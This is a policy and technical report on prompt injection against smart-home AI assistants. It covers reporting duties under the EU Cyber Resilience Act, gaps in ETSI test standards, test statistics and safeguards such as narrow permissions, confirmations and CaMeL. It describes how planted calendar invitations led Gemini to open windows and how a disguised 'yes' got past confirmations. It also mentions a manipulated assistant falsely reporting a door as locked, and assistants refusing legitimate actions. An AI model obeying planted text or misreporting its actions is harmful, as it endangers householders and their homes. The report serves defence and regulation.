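A company that supplies only the model as a service has no duty under Article 14. The NIS2 law requires cloud providers to report significant incidents, but an attack that opened forty sets of blinds would probably not count as one.

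From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell the component's maintainer. Addleshaw Goddard says the guidance waives this if the manufacturer can confirm that the maintainer already knows. The Act doesn't require the supplier of a finished service to warn device makers, so a speaker maker needs a contract that requires the supplier to warn it.

For Home Assistant, the Open Home Foundation may have to report as an open-source steward. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) applies this duty to stewards only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. It is unclear whether the duty has started, because ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes the platform as open to stewards "once applicable". Even if it has, the foundation could say that the weakness was in the chatbot.

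### Can a model's behaviour be a faulty component?

According to SCHUTZWERK's reading of the guidance, reporting a vulnerability that comes from another company's component is voluntary unless the vulnerable code is in the product, an attacker can reach it there, and someone has exploited it there.

A manufacturer can answer these questions for a faulty software library by looking up the version, checking whether the product uses the faulty function and searching for traces of an attack. A language model has no faulty function to check for, because its tendency to follow planted text comes from its training as a whole. The manufacturer can still establish whether the model is in the product. A model downloaded onto a home hub is, but one rented as a cloud service usually isn't.

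The question about reach is easier to adapt. It becomes whether a stranger's text can reach the model while the model can operate the blinds. If two speakers use the same model but only one reads calendar invitations, only that one is open to this attack.

Exploitation is hard to prove in a single home because a model can respond differently each time it reads the same text. Suppose the planted text works 8.5% of the time, the highest rate in the Gray Swan contest. An engineer who replays the invitation once will see nothing unusual 91.5% of the time, so a failed replay is weak evidence that there was no attack. If the attempts are independent, the engineer needs 34 of them for a 95% chance of at least one success. The company must also still have the version of the model that was running at the time. It would have much stronger evidence of an attack if it found the same invitation before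 the same command in forty homes.

The company also has to decide what counts as one vulnerability. The route from the stranger's text to the device, such as a calendar invitation that can open blinds without confirmation, is a better unit than the model's general tendency to follow planted text or each new wording. The company can describe that route to the authorities, block it and check whether anyone else has used it. If the general tendency were the vulnerability, a company that knew of one malicious use before September 2026 could argue that it never has to report another. Counting each wording separately might force the company to report every day.

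### Bounties and public identifiers

Many companies pay outsiders who find security flaws. Their programmes usually distinguish attacks that use planted text from jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its rules.

Google's bounty for AI products, launched in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks but covers planted text that makes an assistant take harmful actions. Google's example is unlocking a door through Google Home. Amazon's invitation-only bounty for its Nova models, which began in November 2025, includes prompt injection. Anthropic's model bounty, expanded in 2024, focused on jailbreaks that work across many topics.

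OpenAI's original 2023 bug bounty excluded problems with what its models say. In March 2026 the company added a safety bounty that covers attacks in which planted text takes control of an agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. This threshold is sensible for filtering submissions, but a much less reliable attack could still open the blinds in forty homes if the attacker sent enough invitations.

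Security flaws often receive a public number from the CVE programme, an international catalogue, so that companies can refer to each flaw by the same name. Prompt injection flaws can receive one too. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to EchoLeak, a flaw that let a planted email make its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, leak data. The entry names Microsoft's product and not the language model inside it, which fits with treating the attack's route as the vulnerability.

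Companies often fix cloud services without requesting a CVE number, since customers have nothing to install. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't fully solve this, because ENISA adds a reported vulnerability to the European database only if it is publicly known, a fix or mitigation is available, and the manufacturer agrees. A speaker maker that licenses its language model from another company may therefore have no public entry to check.

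### Britain and the United States

Britain's rule on security contacts lets people report problems to the manufacturer, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to report attacks to the government. If the forty homes were in Leeds, the company could answer each householder's complaint without telling anyone that the other homes had been attacked too. Another law might require it to report the attacks, such as data protection law if the attacker had also obtained personal data.

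The US has no general federal duty to report attacks on household devices. Listed companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors, but an attack on forty sets of blinds is unlikely to be material to a company as large as Amazon. State data breach laws apply when someone obtains certain personal information, so they would not cover an attacker who only operates a motor. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, publishes a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, but it includes only those with a CVE number, so a vulnerability used to attack a cloud assistant could easily be missing.

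### Reporting a weakness that nobody can fully fix

In October 2023, while the Act was a draft, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that rapid reporting would give governments a store of unpatched vulnerabilities. Intelligence agencies might use them, and criminals could exploit them if they leaked. The worry is greater for language models in one respect, because a planted instruction that works on one assistant may work on others, as happened in the Gray Swan contest.

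The final text addresses part of this objection. The early warning doesn't have to explain how to carry out the attack, the 72-hour notification has to give only the attack's general nature, and national teams can delay passing the information on. The fact that attacks transfer between models is also a reason to share warnings quickly, since other assistant companies could block the same route before anyone used it against their customers. But Article 14 requires manufacturers to report to the authorities and warn the product's users. It doesn't require anyone to alert the other companies whose assistants may have the same weakness.

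## Would the required security tests catch a manipulated assistant?

The tests in ETSI's current draft of a European standard for home assistants probably wouldn't catch a manipulated assistant. Manufacturers that follow the final version should be able to assess their own products. The draft contains detailed tests of passwords, encryption, updates and access rights, but it doesn't require a tester to plant an instruction in a calendar invitation and see whether the assistant follows it. Other standards deal directly with attacks on AI, but they are voluntary and don't set a pass mark.

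### Who carries out the assessment

Under Article 32 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the maker of an ordinary product, such as an electric heater, can assess it without outside help. Home assistants are in class I, the less strictly regulated of the Act's two classes of important products. Their makers can also assess them alone, but only if they have fully applied one of the following:

- a harmonised standard
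- technical specifications that the Commission has adopted itself
- a European cybersecurity certification scheme, at the level "substantial" or higher

Otherwise the manufacturer needs a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national authority. The notified body can examine the design and test a sample, and the manufacturer must then keep production in line with that sample. Alternatively, it can approve and monitor the manufacturer's whole quality system. A manufacturer that has applied only part of a standard needs the notified body for the remaining requirements. Makers of free and open-source assistants can assess their own products if they publish the technical documentation.

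The assessment route could affect how hard anyone tries to mislead the model. A notified body judges the product against the Act's general requirements, which include protecting commands against manipulation, so it could test the assistant by attacking it with planted text. A manufacturer that follows the standard only has to run the standard's tests. Its risk assessment must still cover threats that the standard omits, but no outsider checks that assessment before the product goes on sale.

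### The draft standard and the autumn vote

EN 304 631 is ETSI's draft standard *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026). In August, Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act* listed it among 17 drafts for the Act's product categories. A separate draft covers smart home security products, including door locks.

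The public enquiry and vote on the home assistant standard ran from 20 July to 12 October 2026. Approvals were expected to continue until November, depending on the standard, according to CADE's *ETSI opens approval process for 17 standards*. No result for the home assistant standard seems to have appeared by early December, although the first European standard supporting the Act came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

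Even a positive vote wouldn't give manufacturers a presumption of conformity. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission must first receive the text, assess it and decide whether to cite it. The presumption would then apply only to the requirements the standard covers. The draft covers the product's properties and, for handling vulnerabilities after sale, refers to another standard that is still in preparation.

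If the Commission hasn't cited the assistant standard by December 2027, most makers of home assistants will need an assessment by a notified body or a suitable certificate. That would be slower and more expensive, but might lead to a tougher test of the model.

### What counts as a dangerous function

ETSI defines a "virtual assistant function" as one that can process natural language prompts and responds to input to help a user. The input can come from a person, the surroundings, or another device or service. The response can be information, a change to data, a command to another device or a physical action. The definition is broad enough to include a language model that reads a calendar and operates a window.

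Most of the protections depend on a second term, a "function whose use can cause harm". It covers any function that can do at least one of these things:

- affect people's safety or privacy
- affect the availability of other devices, services or networks
- send confidential data, or data that would cause harm if someone tampered with it
- change such sensitive data, or the functions that depend on it

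Each function has a low, medium or high impact class, and an assistant that operates another device takes on the class of the function it controls. An assistant that can unlock a door therefore needs more protection than one that only switches lamps. This is sensible, but the draft's guidance on choosing a class has no criteria specifically for functions that endanger people. Its criteria cover data, delays and tampering. For tampering, the high class covers "significant or even irreversible" effects such as personal or financial harm, so by analogy, unlocking a front door should also be high.

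These tests can cover a model in the cloud. The draft treats remote data processing as a software component of the assistant and applies its requirements to that processing where relevant. Google would therefore have to assess its own model, but not a licensed model that counts as a finished service.

The draft's definitions, technical requirements and list of threats don't mention language models, prompt injection or artificial intelligence. An interim draft that ETSI circulated in April mentions large language models on its cover page, but only in a request that people not use them to write comments.

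### Can a pattern rule filter ordinary language?

The draft has two requirements for data that arrives from outside. Input validation "rejects input data if it does not meet an accepted pattern". In ETSI's example, a form that expects a year of birth accepts only whole numbers between 1900 and the current year. Input sanitisation removes or alters dangerous parts of the data. In ETSI's example, before text reaches a database, the software strips out characters that the database would treat as commands.

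Both methods work well when software can tell data from instructions by their form. For example, a year of birth has four digits, and a database command has a known syntax. In a calendar invitation, both data and instructions can be ordinary English. "Bring the blinds samples and open the window display file" could be a note to a colleague, while "when she thanks you, open the window" could be an attack. A rule that rejected every invitation containing "open" and "window" would block legitimate messages and miss an attacker who wrote "let some air in" or used another language.

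ETSI acknowledges part of this problem in a note in the draft, which says that the pattern for a broad purpose is typically less specific than one for a narrow purpose. For an assistant that accepts free language, the pattern could be little more than "text of reasonable length". An assistant with that rule could meet the validation requirement and still read every planted instruction.

The sanitisation requirement is more promising, because it applies where validation can't prevent an incident. A filter that looks for planted instructions, like the one Google added after the calendar attack, could count as sanitisation. But the draft's test for sanitisation is to send "common code injection patterns" and observe what the product does. A tester would naturally take that to mean inputs such as database commands. They might also include sentences written to mislead a model, but they could follow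 the standard without doing so.

Validation can also apply to the model's output. If a speaker maker licenses its model from another company, the model's commands reach the maker's software over the internet, so they are external input. The software must reject a command that has the wrong format or would set a heater to 400 degrees. A correctly formatted command to unlock the door would pass, even if someone had manipulated the model into sending it.

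### Access control when the assistant has been misled

The draft's access rules are strict about who may use a dangerous function. The required strength of authentication depends on the function's impact and on how the request arrives. For someone speaking to a speaker in a private home, a medium-impact function needs "basic" authentication and a high-impact one "normal". A request over the internet needs "enhanced" authentication for both. ETSI attaches numbers to these levels:

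| Strength | How often voice recognition may accept a stranger | Maximum chance of guessing a PIN or password |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 1 in 10,000 attempts | 1% in a day |
| Normal | 1 in 20,000 attempts | 0.1% in a month |
| Enhanced | 1 in 20,000 attempts, with fewer rejections of the real user | 0.001% in a year |

Suppose an assistant asks for a four-digit PIN and makes the user wait an hour after three wrong attempts. Someone who keeps guessing for a day has about a 0.7% chance of success, which is within the basic limit. Over a month the chance rises to about 22%, far above the limit for unlocking a door. The manufacturer would need a longer PIN or a stricter lockout.

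These rules would help against a stranger who shouts "unlock the door" through the letterbox. The assistant would have to recognise the voice or ask for a secret, and a tester could confirm that it did.

The draft's tests are much less useful against planted text. They check for outsiders who use a function without authentication, and for authenticated users who gain rights they shouldn't have. A misled assistant may appear to be neither, because it can present valid credentials for a command that its user never wanted. In the calendar attack, for example, the genuine user asked an ordinary question about meetings, and the assistant had permission to operate the windows.

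The requirement to grant only necessary permissions doesn't ensure that an assessment would catch a manipulated assistant either. The manufacturer lists and justifies each permission, and the assessor reviews the documents without testing the product. A company that sells its assistant as a way to control the whole home can easily justify permission to open windows.

Under one reading of the draft, however, the calendar attack would fail the test. The input that triggers a function can come from a service, and a calendar is a service. If the invitation caused the window to open, the person who wrote it arguably used a dangerous function over the internet without authentication. A manufacturer would reply that the user's question was the trigger and the invitation was only data. That describes the intended design well enough, but it fits poorly with what happened, because the user's question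 had nothing to do with windows.

Whether a tester would reach this point depends on the manufacturer's paperwork. The manufacturer must list every way of triggering each dangerous function, and the tester checks the list by inspecting the product and scanning its interfaces. A scan can reveal an open network port that the manufacturer forgot to list, but to discover that a sentence in a calendar can open a window, the tester would have to suspect it and try it.

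The draft's list of threats seems to be designed for other attacks. The draft lists misuse of a dangerous function as a threat and counters it mainly with access control, limited interfaces and logs. It includes input validation and sanitisation only under a different threat, the exploitation of software flaws. It rates the remaining risk from all 19 listed threats as acceptable.

### Known vulnerabilities and logs

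The test for known exploitable vulnerabilities is unlikely to catch a model's tendency to follow planted text, even if researchers have already published the weakness. The assessor either looks up the product's software components in the European vulnerability database or runs a vulnerability scanner. Companies often fix cloud services without creating a public entry, and a scanner mostly searches for software with recorded flaws.

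The product also passes if the assessor finds known vulnerabilities that the manufacturer's remediation plan covers. This is more lenient than the Act's wording, which bars such vulnerabilities at the time of sale. The test's rule could suit a weakness that nobody can fully remove, but it could also let a manufacturer sell an assistant that is open to a repeatable attack, as long as the plan covers it.

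The second test concerns logs. Under the draft, an assistant with a high-impact function must record every attempt to access its functions or data, including personal calendar entries. The log might therefore show that the assistant read the calendar just before it opened the window. The assistant must normally keep log entries for 28 days or until 1,000 newer ones have accumulated. The draft doesn't require it to keep the text the model read, which an investigator would need to recognise the same invitation in other homes.

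### The tests for ordinary connected devices

The older device standards would be no better at finding a misled assistant. ETSI's companion specification, TS 103 701, describes how to test products against EN 303 645. The manufacturer declares which provisions the device meets and explains how, and the tester compares the explanation with the device. For passwords, the tester checks that two units don't share one. For input, the tester sends data that the device shouldn't accept and looks for a malfunction. A valid unlock command from a misled assistant would pass, as it would under the assistant draft.

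EN 18031, the standard for the EU's current rules on wireless devices, uses decision trees. The assessor answers questions about each mechanism, such as whether a function needs access control and whether an exception applies, until the tree ends in a pass, a fail or "not applicable". The assessor also tests the equipment to check the answers. The standard requires validation of input that could affect security, but it doesn't cover a model in the cloud.

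The Commission could improve the assistant standard by citing it with a restriction, as it did with EN 18031 in January 2025. Under one of the EN 18031 restrictions, a device gets no presumption of conformity from the relevant password clauses if its user can choose not to set a password. Under a similar restriction, following the assistant standard would create no presumption about resistance to planted instructions. Manufacturers would then need a notified body for that point, unless they used one of the other accepted routes.

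### Standards written for AI

Britain's code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. One of its 13 principles covers testing. The code is voluntary, but developers who claim to follow it must test every model and system before release, and companies that claim to follow it must test a system again before deploying it. Both should use independent testers with skills relevant to AI, and developers should share their findings with the companies that deploy their systems.

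An equally relevant principle is that developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests. They should also help companies that use the model prepare for changes, for example by giving them early access.

ETSI turned this code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. It did the same with the British code on connected devices, part of which later became law. The AI standard could also become law, but for now it is voluntary. It isn't a harmonised standard under the Cyber Resilience Act, so following it gives a manufacturer no presumption of conformity, though the test results could support the manufacturer's risk assessment.

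EN 304 223 would be most useful for licensed models, because it applies to the model's developer as well as the company that deploys the model. A speaker maker could require its supplier to follow the standard and hand over the test results. The assistant draft would let the maker reuse a supplier's evidence if it covered the same tests and was still valid. But the draft doesn't specify a test for planted text or reference EN 304 223, although ETSI produced both documents.

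| Standard | Does it cover a cloud model? | Typical test of input | Legal status for home assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EN 303 645 | Only partly, through the device's associated services | Data the device shouldn't accept | Voluntary, but the basis of several national rules |
| EN 18031 | No | Data that could affect the equipment's security | Gives a presumption under the current wireless rules, with restrictions |
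| Draft EN 304 631 | Yes, if the manufacturer developed it | Data outside the accepted pattern, and code injection | None until the Commission cites it |
| EN 304 223 | Yes | Security tests suited to AI, with no fixed set of attacks | Voluntary |

The AI standard's weakness is that it sets no pass mark. A company could claim to have tested its assistant after trying ten planted messages or 10,000, whatever the results.

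### How many successful tests are enough?

Suppose a tester sends an assistant 300 planted instructions and it ignores all of them. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability *p* of misleading the assistant, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^300. The usual 95% confidence limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The result is therefore evidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials, which statisticians call the rule of three, gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

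A failure rate of 1% would be respectable for speech recognition, where the user simply repeats the request. It is much less reassuring against an attacker, whose chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63%. Longer tests give better assurance:

| Trials with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that 100 attempts at that rate succeed at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
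| 30 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Running thirty thousand trials is realistic for a model that reads text, because software can send the messages and check which commands come back, but it would be impractical if someone had to speak each request aloud.

Chance also affects whether a product passes. Suppose an assistant passes if it has no failures in 300 trials. A model that fails 0.5% of the time, the lowest rate in the Gray Swan contest, would pass about 22% of the time. Two laboratories testing that model would disagree about a third of the time. A manufacturer could also repeat the test until the assistant passed and submit only that result.

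A longer test that tolerates a few failures is fairer. If the rule allowed at most 20 failures in 3,000 trials, an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass about 92% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would pass less than 4% of the time. Results for assistants between those rates would still be unpredictable, but regulators could choose the limit to make this matter less.

The draft already sets a limit of this kind for voice recognition. To show with 95% confidence that a system accepts strangers no more than once in 20,000 attempts, a laboratory would need almost 60,000 independent attempts without an error. The draft only requires the assessor to determine the rate, and its test steps don't specify a number of attempts or a confidence level.

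### Attackers who adapt and models that change

All of these calculations assume that the trials resemble later attacks. A similar assumption is reasonable when testing the strength of a door hinge, because everyday wear doesn't adapt to the test. But an attacker can try different wordings in private, keep the one that works and send it to a thousand homes. The risk then depends on the success rate of the attacker's best message, which could be close to 100% even if the average message in the test almost never worked.

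*The Attacker Moves Second* (Milad Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. A fixed list of test messages would be especially easy to pass, because developers could train their models to refuse exactly those messages.

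The assumption that trials are independent is also doubtful. A tester may learn little more from three hundred rewordings of one trick than from the first few, because a model that resists or falls for one version may well do the same with many others. A tester needs different kinds of attack as well as a large number of messages.

A test result also applies only to the version tested, which is a problem for the US label too. Changing the system prompt or connecting a new source of text, such as a shopping list that guests can edit, could change the result even if the model stays the same. An automated test can be rerun cheaply after each change, but hiring a team of skilled attackers is expensive, and their work may take weeks.

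### Why standards bodies want repeatable tests

ETSI has good reasons to prefer tests with a clear verdict. The draft's test steps should give the same result whenever someone repeats them. A manufacturer that assesses its own product needs to know when it has finished. An authority in another country must be able to repeat the work, especially if the outcome could be a recall or a fine of millions of euros. If the result depended on how inventive the tester was, a small company could fail while a larger rival with a worse product passed.

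A poor AI test could also mislead buyers and courts into thinking an assistant was safe against manipulation when it had only passed on 300 familiar messages, and the manufacturer would have a certificate to show them. Leaving manipulation to the risk assessment at least avoids that false assurance.

These are strong arguments against a single score for the model, but they don't justify leaving planted text out of the standard. The draft's general assessment rules already allow penetration tests, and they give resistance to a specified level of attacker as an example of a pass mark. ETSI could require tests against a minimum set of planted instructions, updated regularly, and use them to find bad products without treating a pass as proof of a good one. An assistant that opened the window in response to the published calendar attack would fail, and any laboratory could confirm the result.

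A second test could avoid the model's unpredictability by bypassing the model. The tester would assume an attacker had completely misled the model, send an unlock command directly to the software that receives the model's output, and check whether the door opened without the householder's confirmation. That software follows fixed rules, so the result should be the same every time. The result would also remain valid after a change of model, as long as the software and its settings stayed the same.

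## Which safeguards could the rules require?

Some safeguards still work after someone has misled the language model, because the device or ordinary software around the model applies them. In experiments, the best-tested ones reduced the success rate of manipulation attempts from between 13% and 70% to 7% or less, but none of those experiments involved household devices. The Cyber Resilience Act's general requirements probably already call for some of these safeguards in risky products, but Britain's three requirements call for none.

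### What Google changed after the calendar study

Google listed four changes in its full response, which Nassi and colleagues printed with their study. Gemini now requires users to approve potentially risky operations that involve their documents and email, several apps at once, or control of devices. Google also improved its detection of suspicious links, added a classifier that filters out planted instructions, and reran the original attacks with many variations. It published no success rates from before or after the changes.

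Some of these defences use fixed rules, including confirmations, link cleaning and limits on which tools can follow one another. Gavish explains that these run from a central policy engine, so Google can adjust them faster than it can retrain a model. But the classifier is a model, and an attacker may fool it.

The later SafeBreach attack with a misleading "yes" bypassed these confirmations. According to The Hacker News (2026), after Google's changes Gemini refused a plain delayed instruction every time, but Or Yair, one of the calendar researchers, could still operate windows, boilers and lights by disguising the question. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* reports that Google responded by improving its classifiers, so the confirmation step still depends partly on a model detecting an attack.

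Nassi and colleagues estimated the effect of a fuller set of measures, which included isolating the assistant's components from one another and requiring confirmation whenever outside data influences an action. They estimated that the risk of an attacker opening the windows would fall from critical to medium, and the risks for the boiler and the lights from high to low. They based these ratings on their judgement of the skill, equipment and time an attacker would then need, and did not test them with attacks.

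### Limits in the device

A heater's firmware can reject any target above 25°C and switch the heater off after four hours unless someone presses a button. These limits apply whether a command comes from the householder, a stranger or a model that has made an error, and the model can't override them. By contrast, the sample prompt in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* gives the permitted range for a lamp's brightness as part of the model's input, so misleading text can lead the model to send a command outside that range.

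Device limits reduce the damage from manipulation but don't make it succeed less often. There seem to be no measurements from 2025 or 2026 of how much harm they prevent in homes, and the argument for them comes from ordinary safety engineering. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025) describes an agent that screens requests against more than 50 suspicious text patterns, but its designers also call for device-level safeguards before real use.

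Preventing a language model from setting a heater above 25°C makes the heater only slightly less useful, since someone who wants 27°C can set it by hand. But a manipulated model could still heat an empty house to 25°C, or turn the heating off in January, so the heater also needs a minimum temperature to keep pipes from freezing. Such limits could help a manufacturer meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirement to limit the damage from an attack, and its duty under the General Product Safety Regulation to deal with foreseeable mistakes.

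### Narrow permissions for each tool

An assistant answering a question about tomorrow's meetings needs to read the calendar but doesn't need to open windows. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which software can narrow permissions, including which tools the model is shown, whether the current step needs a tool, and which values the model may give it. If a user says "Air the bedroom", the software might therefore let the model open the bedroom window but no others.

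In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) tested permissions that a small, formally verified operating-system kernel enforces. The benchmark, AgentDojo, gives an agent office and banking tasks and plants an attacker's instructions in the data it reads. When the agent could use only the functions its task needed, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48% to 7%. With the same restriction and no attack, the agent completed 58% of its tasks, down from 68%. The experiment had only 37 tasks, too few to tell whether that drop was real or due to chance.

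Every attack that still succeeded used functions the task needed. In about half of them, the agent had permission to send money to pay a bill and sent it to the attacker instead. The permissions came from the benchmark's own solutions, so a company that has to set permissions before it knows the request would probably allow more.

Rules that limit the values passed to a tool, such as the recipient of a message, can close part of this gap. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rules for each task that covered both tools and values, and ordinary software checked every tool call against them. The share of attacks that succeeded on the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in the number of tasks completed. On a second benchmark it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools that closely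 resembled legitimate ones.

Households are harder to protect because someone has to choose the agent's permissions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent often has no developer to set its access rules, only a user who may know nothing about security. People also tend to grant more access because it is convenient. Home Assistant's own interface for language models reaches only the devices a user has exposed and excludes administrative tasks. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, found this interface too limited for an agent that troubleshoots a home, so they used a broader one.

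Narrow permissions fit the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements to control access and limit the attack surface. ETSI's draft standard for home assistants includes least privilege and the ability to revoke permissions.

### Confirmation before risky actions

A confirmation is much more useful if the model can't influence the question. Ordinary software could turn the model's command into the question "Open the bedroom window?" and show it in an app with two buttons. A planted message could still trigger the question, but it couldn't disguise the question the way Yair's attack did. A spoken "yes" in the middle of a conversation is weaker evidence of consent than a button press.

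Progent limits approval requests by automatically applying any change that narrows the agent's permissions and requiring approval only for changes that widen them. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of changes widened permissions. No attack succeeded when a person carefully reviewed the initial rules and every change that widened permissions, but few householders would be that careful.

Asking the user to confirm a command could satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act's requirement to protect commands against manipulation the user hasn't authorised, provided the user can tell what they are authorising.

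### Separating the user's words from outside text

The simplest method is to put labels around outside text and instruct the model not to obey anything inside them. The home energy agent does this with users' requests. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, objects that outside text can't be unambiguously separated from instructions within a single prompt, because the model still processes everything as one text.

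A design called CaMeL avoids this problem by using two models. Suppose someone says, "What's on tomorrow? And lock the front door." The planning model receives only those words and writes a short program that reads the calendar, summarises it and locks the door. A second model reads the calendar entries but can't use any tools. If an entry contains an instruction to open a window, that instruction may end up in the summary, but the program has no step that opens a window.

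*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested this design on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Across five models, the average rate of successful attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent copied outside text into its instructions to another, which treated all of it as its user's words. Sending outside text through a separate channel reduced the rate to zero. One of the models, GPT-5.5, had resisted every attack without these protections, but the researchers warn that the benchmark's attacks may just have been too weak.

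A fixed command format is safer for assistants that control other brands' devices. Amazon's Lock directive, for example, has no room for planted text because it contains only a fixed command and the information needed to deliver it. If the lock maker replaced its add-on with a language model that accepted requests in ordinary English, Alexa could pass a stranger's instruction to the model.

Of these safeguards, CaMeL has the largest measured drop in tasks completed, averaging 21.6 percentage points on a separate benchmark, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. This is mainly because the planner has to write its program before it reads any data. A request such as "Do what Anna's message asks" may therefore fail, because it requires the assistant to follow outside text. Outside text can also influence a planned choice. If the user asks for the guest room to be warm whenever the calendar shows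 a visitor, a fake entry will turn on the heater.

Microphones and cameras make separation harder, because the assistant has to work out who is speaking and to whom. For *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 17 short household scenes, including speech from a television and text on a screen. Only three scenes called for action. Most of the model-based systems avoided nearly all the unsafe actions but carried out none of the three legitimate ones, and all the model-based systems missed a real fall. The researchers judged that conventional detectors would have caught the fall but also acted in every other scene. The pilot is too small to give reliable rates, but it shows why a regulator should not judge an assistant only by how often it refuses.

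Separation, like confirmation, addresses the requirement on manipulated commands. Requiring CaMeL itself by law would be unwise, given its cost and how quickly these designs are changing.

### Logs that the householder can read

Logs can help a householder distinguish an attack from a mistake if they record what led to each action. An entry such as "Window opened at 14:02, after the assistant read an invitation from an unknown sender" shows what to report and which access to turn off. The action and time alone are not much help. Logs don't prevent the first attack, and no study seems to have measured how far they reduce later ones.

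The device should identify the sender of each command from the sender's credentials, not from a name in the message. Alhindi's system does this through the kernel, so a hijacked agent can't record its actions under another agent's name. Nassi and colleagues also recommend telling users about every action and giving them a button to reverse it. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes notices that appear when Gemini blocks planted text, but these can't alert users to attacks that Gemini doesn't detect.

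The rules could require readable logs, which would build on the Cyber Resilience Act's requirement to record activity. ETSI's draft includes giving users access to logs that concern their privacy. The main drawback of readable logs is the risk to privacy, because a detailed log could let one member of a household read another's messages.

### Who could add each safeguard

| Safeguard | Own model | Licensed model | Cross-brand assistant | User-connected model |
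| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Device limits | Device maker | Device maker | Maker of the lock or heater | Maker of the lock or heater |
| Narrow permissions | The company that sells the assistant | Device maker if it writes the software around the model, otherwise the supplier | Assistant company, or the lock maker by offering fewer functions | Householder, through the hub or chatbot settings |
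| Confirmation | The company that sells the assistant | Whoever writes the software that executes commands | Assistant company or lock maker | Lock maker or developer of the hub software |
| Separation of text | The company that sells the assistant | Usually the supplier | Assistant company | Developer of the hub software or chatbot |
| Readable logs | The company that sells the assistant | Supplier for what the model read, device maker for the commands it received | Assistant company for what the model read, lock maker for the commands | Hub software or chatbot for what the model read, lock maker for the commands |

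Device limits are the only safeguard that the lock maker controls in every arrangement. They are therefore the most practical safeguard to require for user-connected models, where the lock maker may be the only company with a clear legal duty.

### A lock that needs a PIN to open

Suppose a front-door lock accepts a "lock" command from any assistant but opens only after someone enters a PIN on its keypad. The lock's firmware checks the PIN, and the assistant never receives it. But people inside can always open the door by hand, which matters in a fire.

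| Event | Does the PIN prevent harm? |
| --- | --- |
| A planted invitation makes the assistant send "unlock" | Yes, the door stays shut |
| A stranger shouts "unlock the door" through the letterbox | Yes |
| The model mishears "lock" as "unlock" | Yes, if the door is already locked; otherwise the door stays unlocked |
| A thief steals the assistant's credentials for the lock | Yes, for unlocking |
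| Planted text locks the door while someone is in the garden | No, though anyone who knows the PIN can get back in |
| The assistant says it has locked the door but hasn't | No |
| A misled assistant persuades the householder to enter the PIN | No |
| Someone watches the householder enter the PIN | No |
| The attacker opens a window instead | No |

A manipulated model can leave a home unsecured without unlocking anything, by ignoring "lock up" at bedtime and replying that the door is secure. This false report is easy to overlook as a risk. The lock could guard against it by showing whether it is actually locked, using a light or sound that its own firmware controls.

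The design makes voice unlocking almost pointless for someone standing at the door, and it prevents an owner who is at work from letting in a courier. It could also exclude someone who can't use a keypad. A rule should therefore require a check that the model can't perform or influence, and allow alternatives such as a key fob or an approval in the lock maker's app. Remote approval would bring back some risk of deception, but it would still block unapproved unlock commands.

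This lock would help its maker meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements to control access and limit damage. In California, it would be good evidence of a "reasonable" security feature, and in Britain it would exceed the legal minimum.

### Proposals for changing the rules

Researchers have mostly addressed their recommendations to developers and users. The ideas below are largely inferred from gaps in the current rules, and most have no known advocate in this form.

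**Guidance on foreseeable use.** The European Commission could state that control by a language model, including a model that has been misled, is a reasonably foreseeable use of any lock, heater or window motor that accepts commands from an assistant. A lock maker could then no longer argue that its product only has to obey valid commands. This option is an inference, and no one is known to back it. The Commission could adopt it without new legislation by including the statement in its planned guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act interact.

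This report infers that Britain could add safeguards against misled models to its list of three requirements. The consumer group Which? has called for broader rules, but on online marketplaces and minimum support periods. A new rule could require that, with factory settings, no assistant can open a door or window without a check outside the model. The government's 2027 consultation on insecure technology would be an obvious place to suggest this rule.

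**Notice of model changes.** Britain's voluntary code on AI security expects developers to help their business customers prepare for major updates, and the Commission's March draft encouraged manufacturers to make sure their cloud providers keep them informed. The idea of making such notice a legal duty for model providers is an inference from these documents. In the EU, the duty would fit best in the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which already requires providers to inform companies that build on their models. The duty would have to name makers of connected devices as recipients too, because a lock maker whose product works with Alexa doesn't build on Alexa's model.

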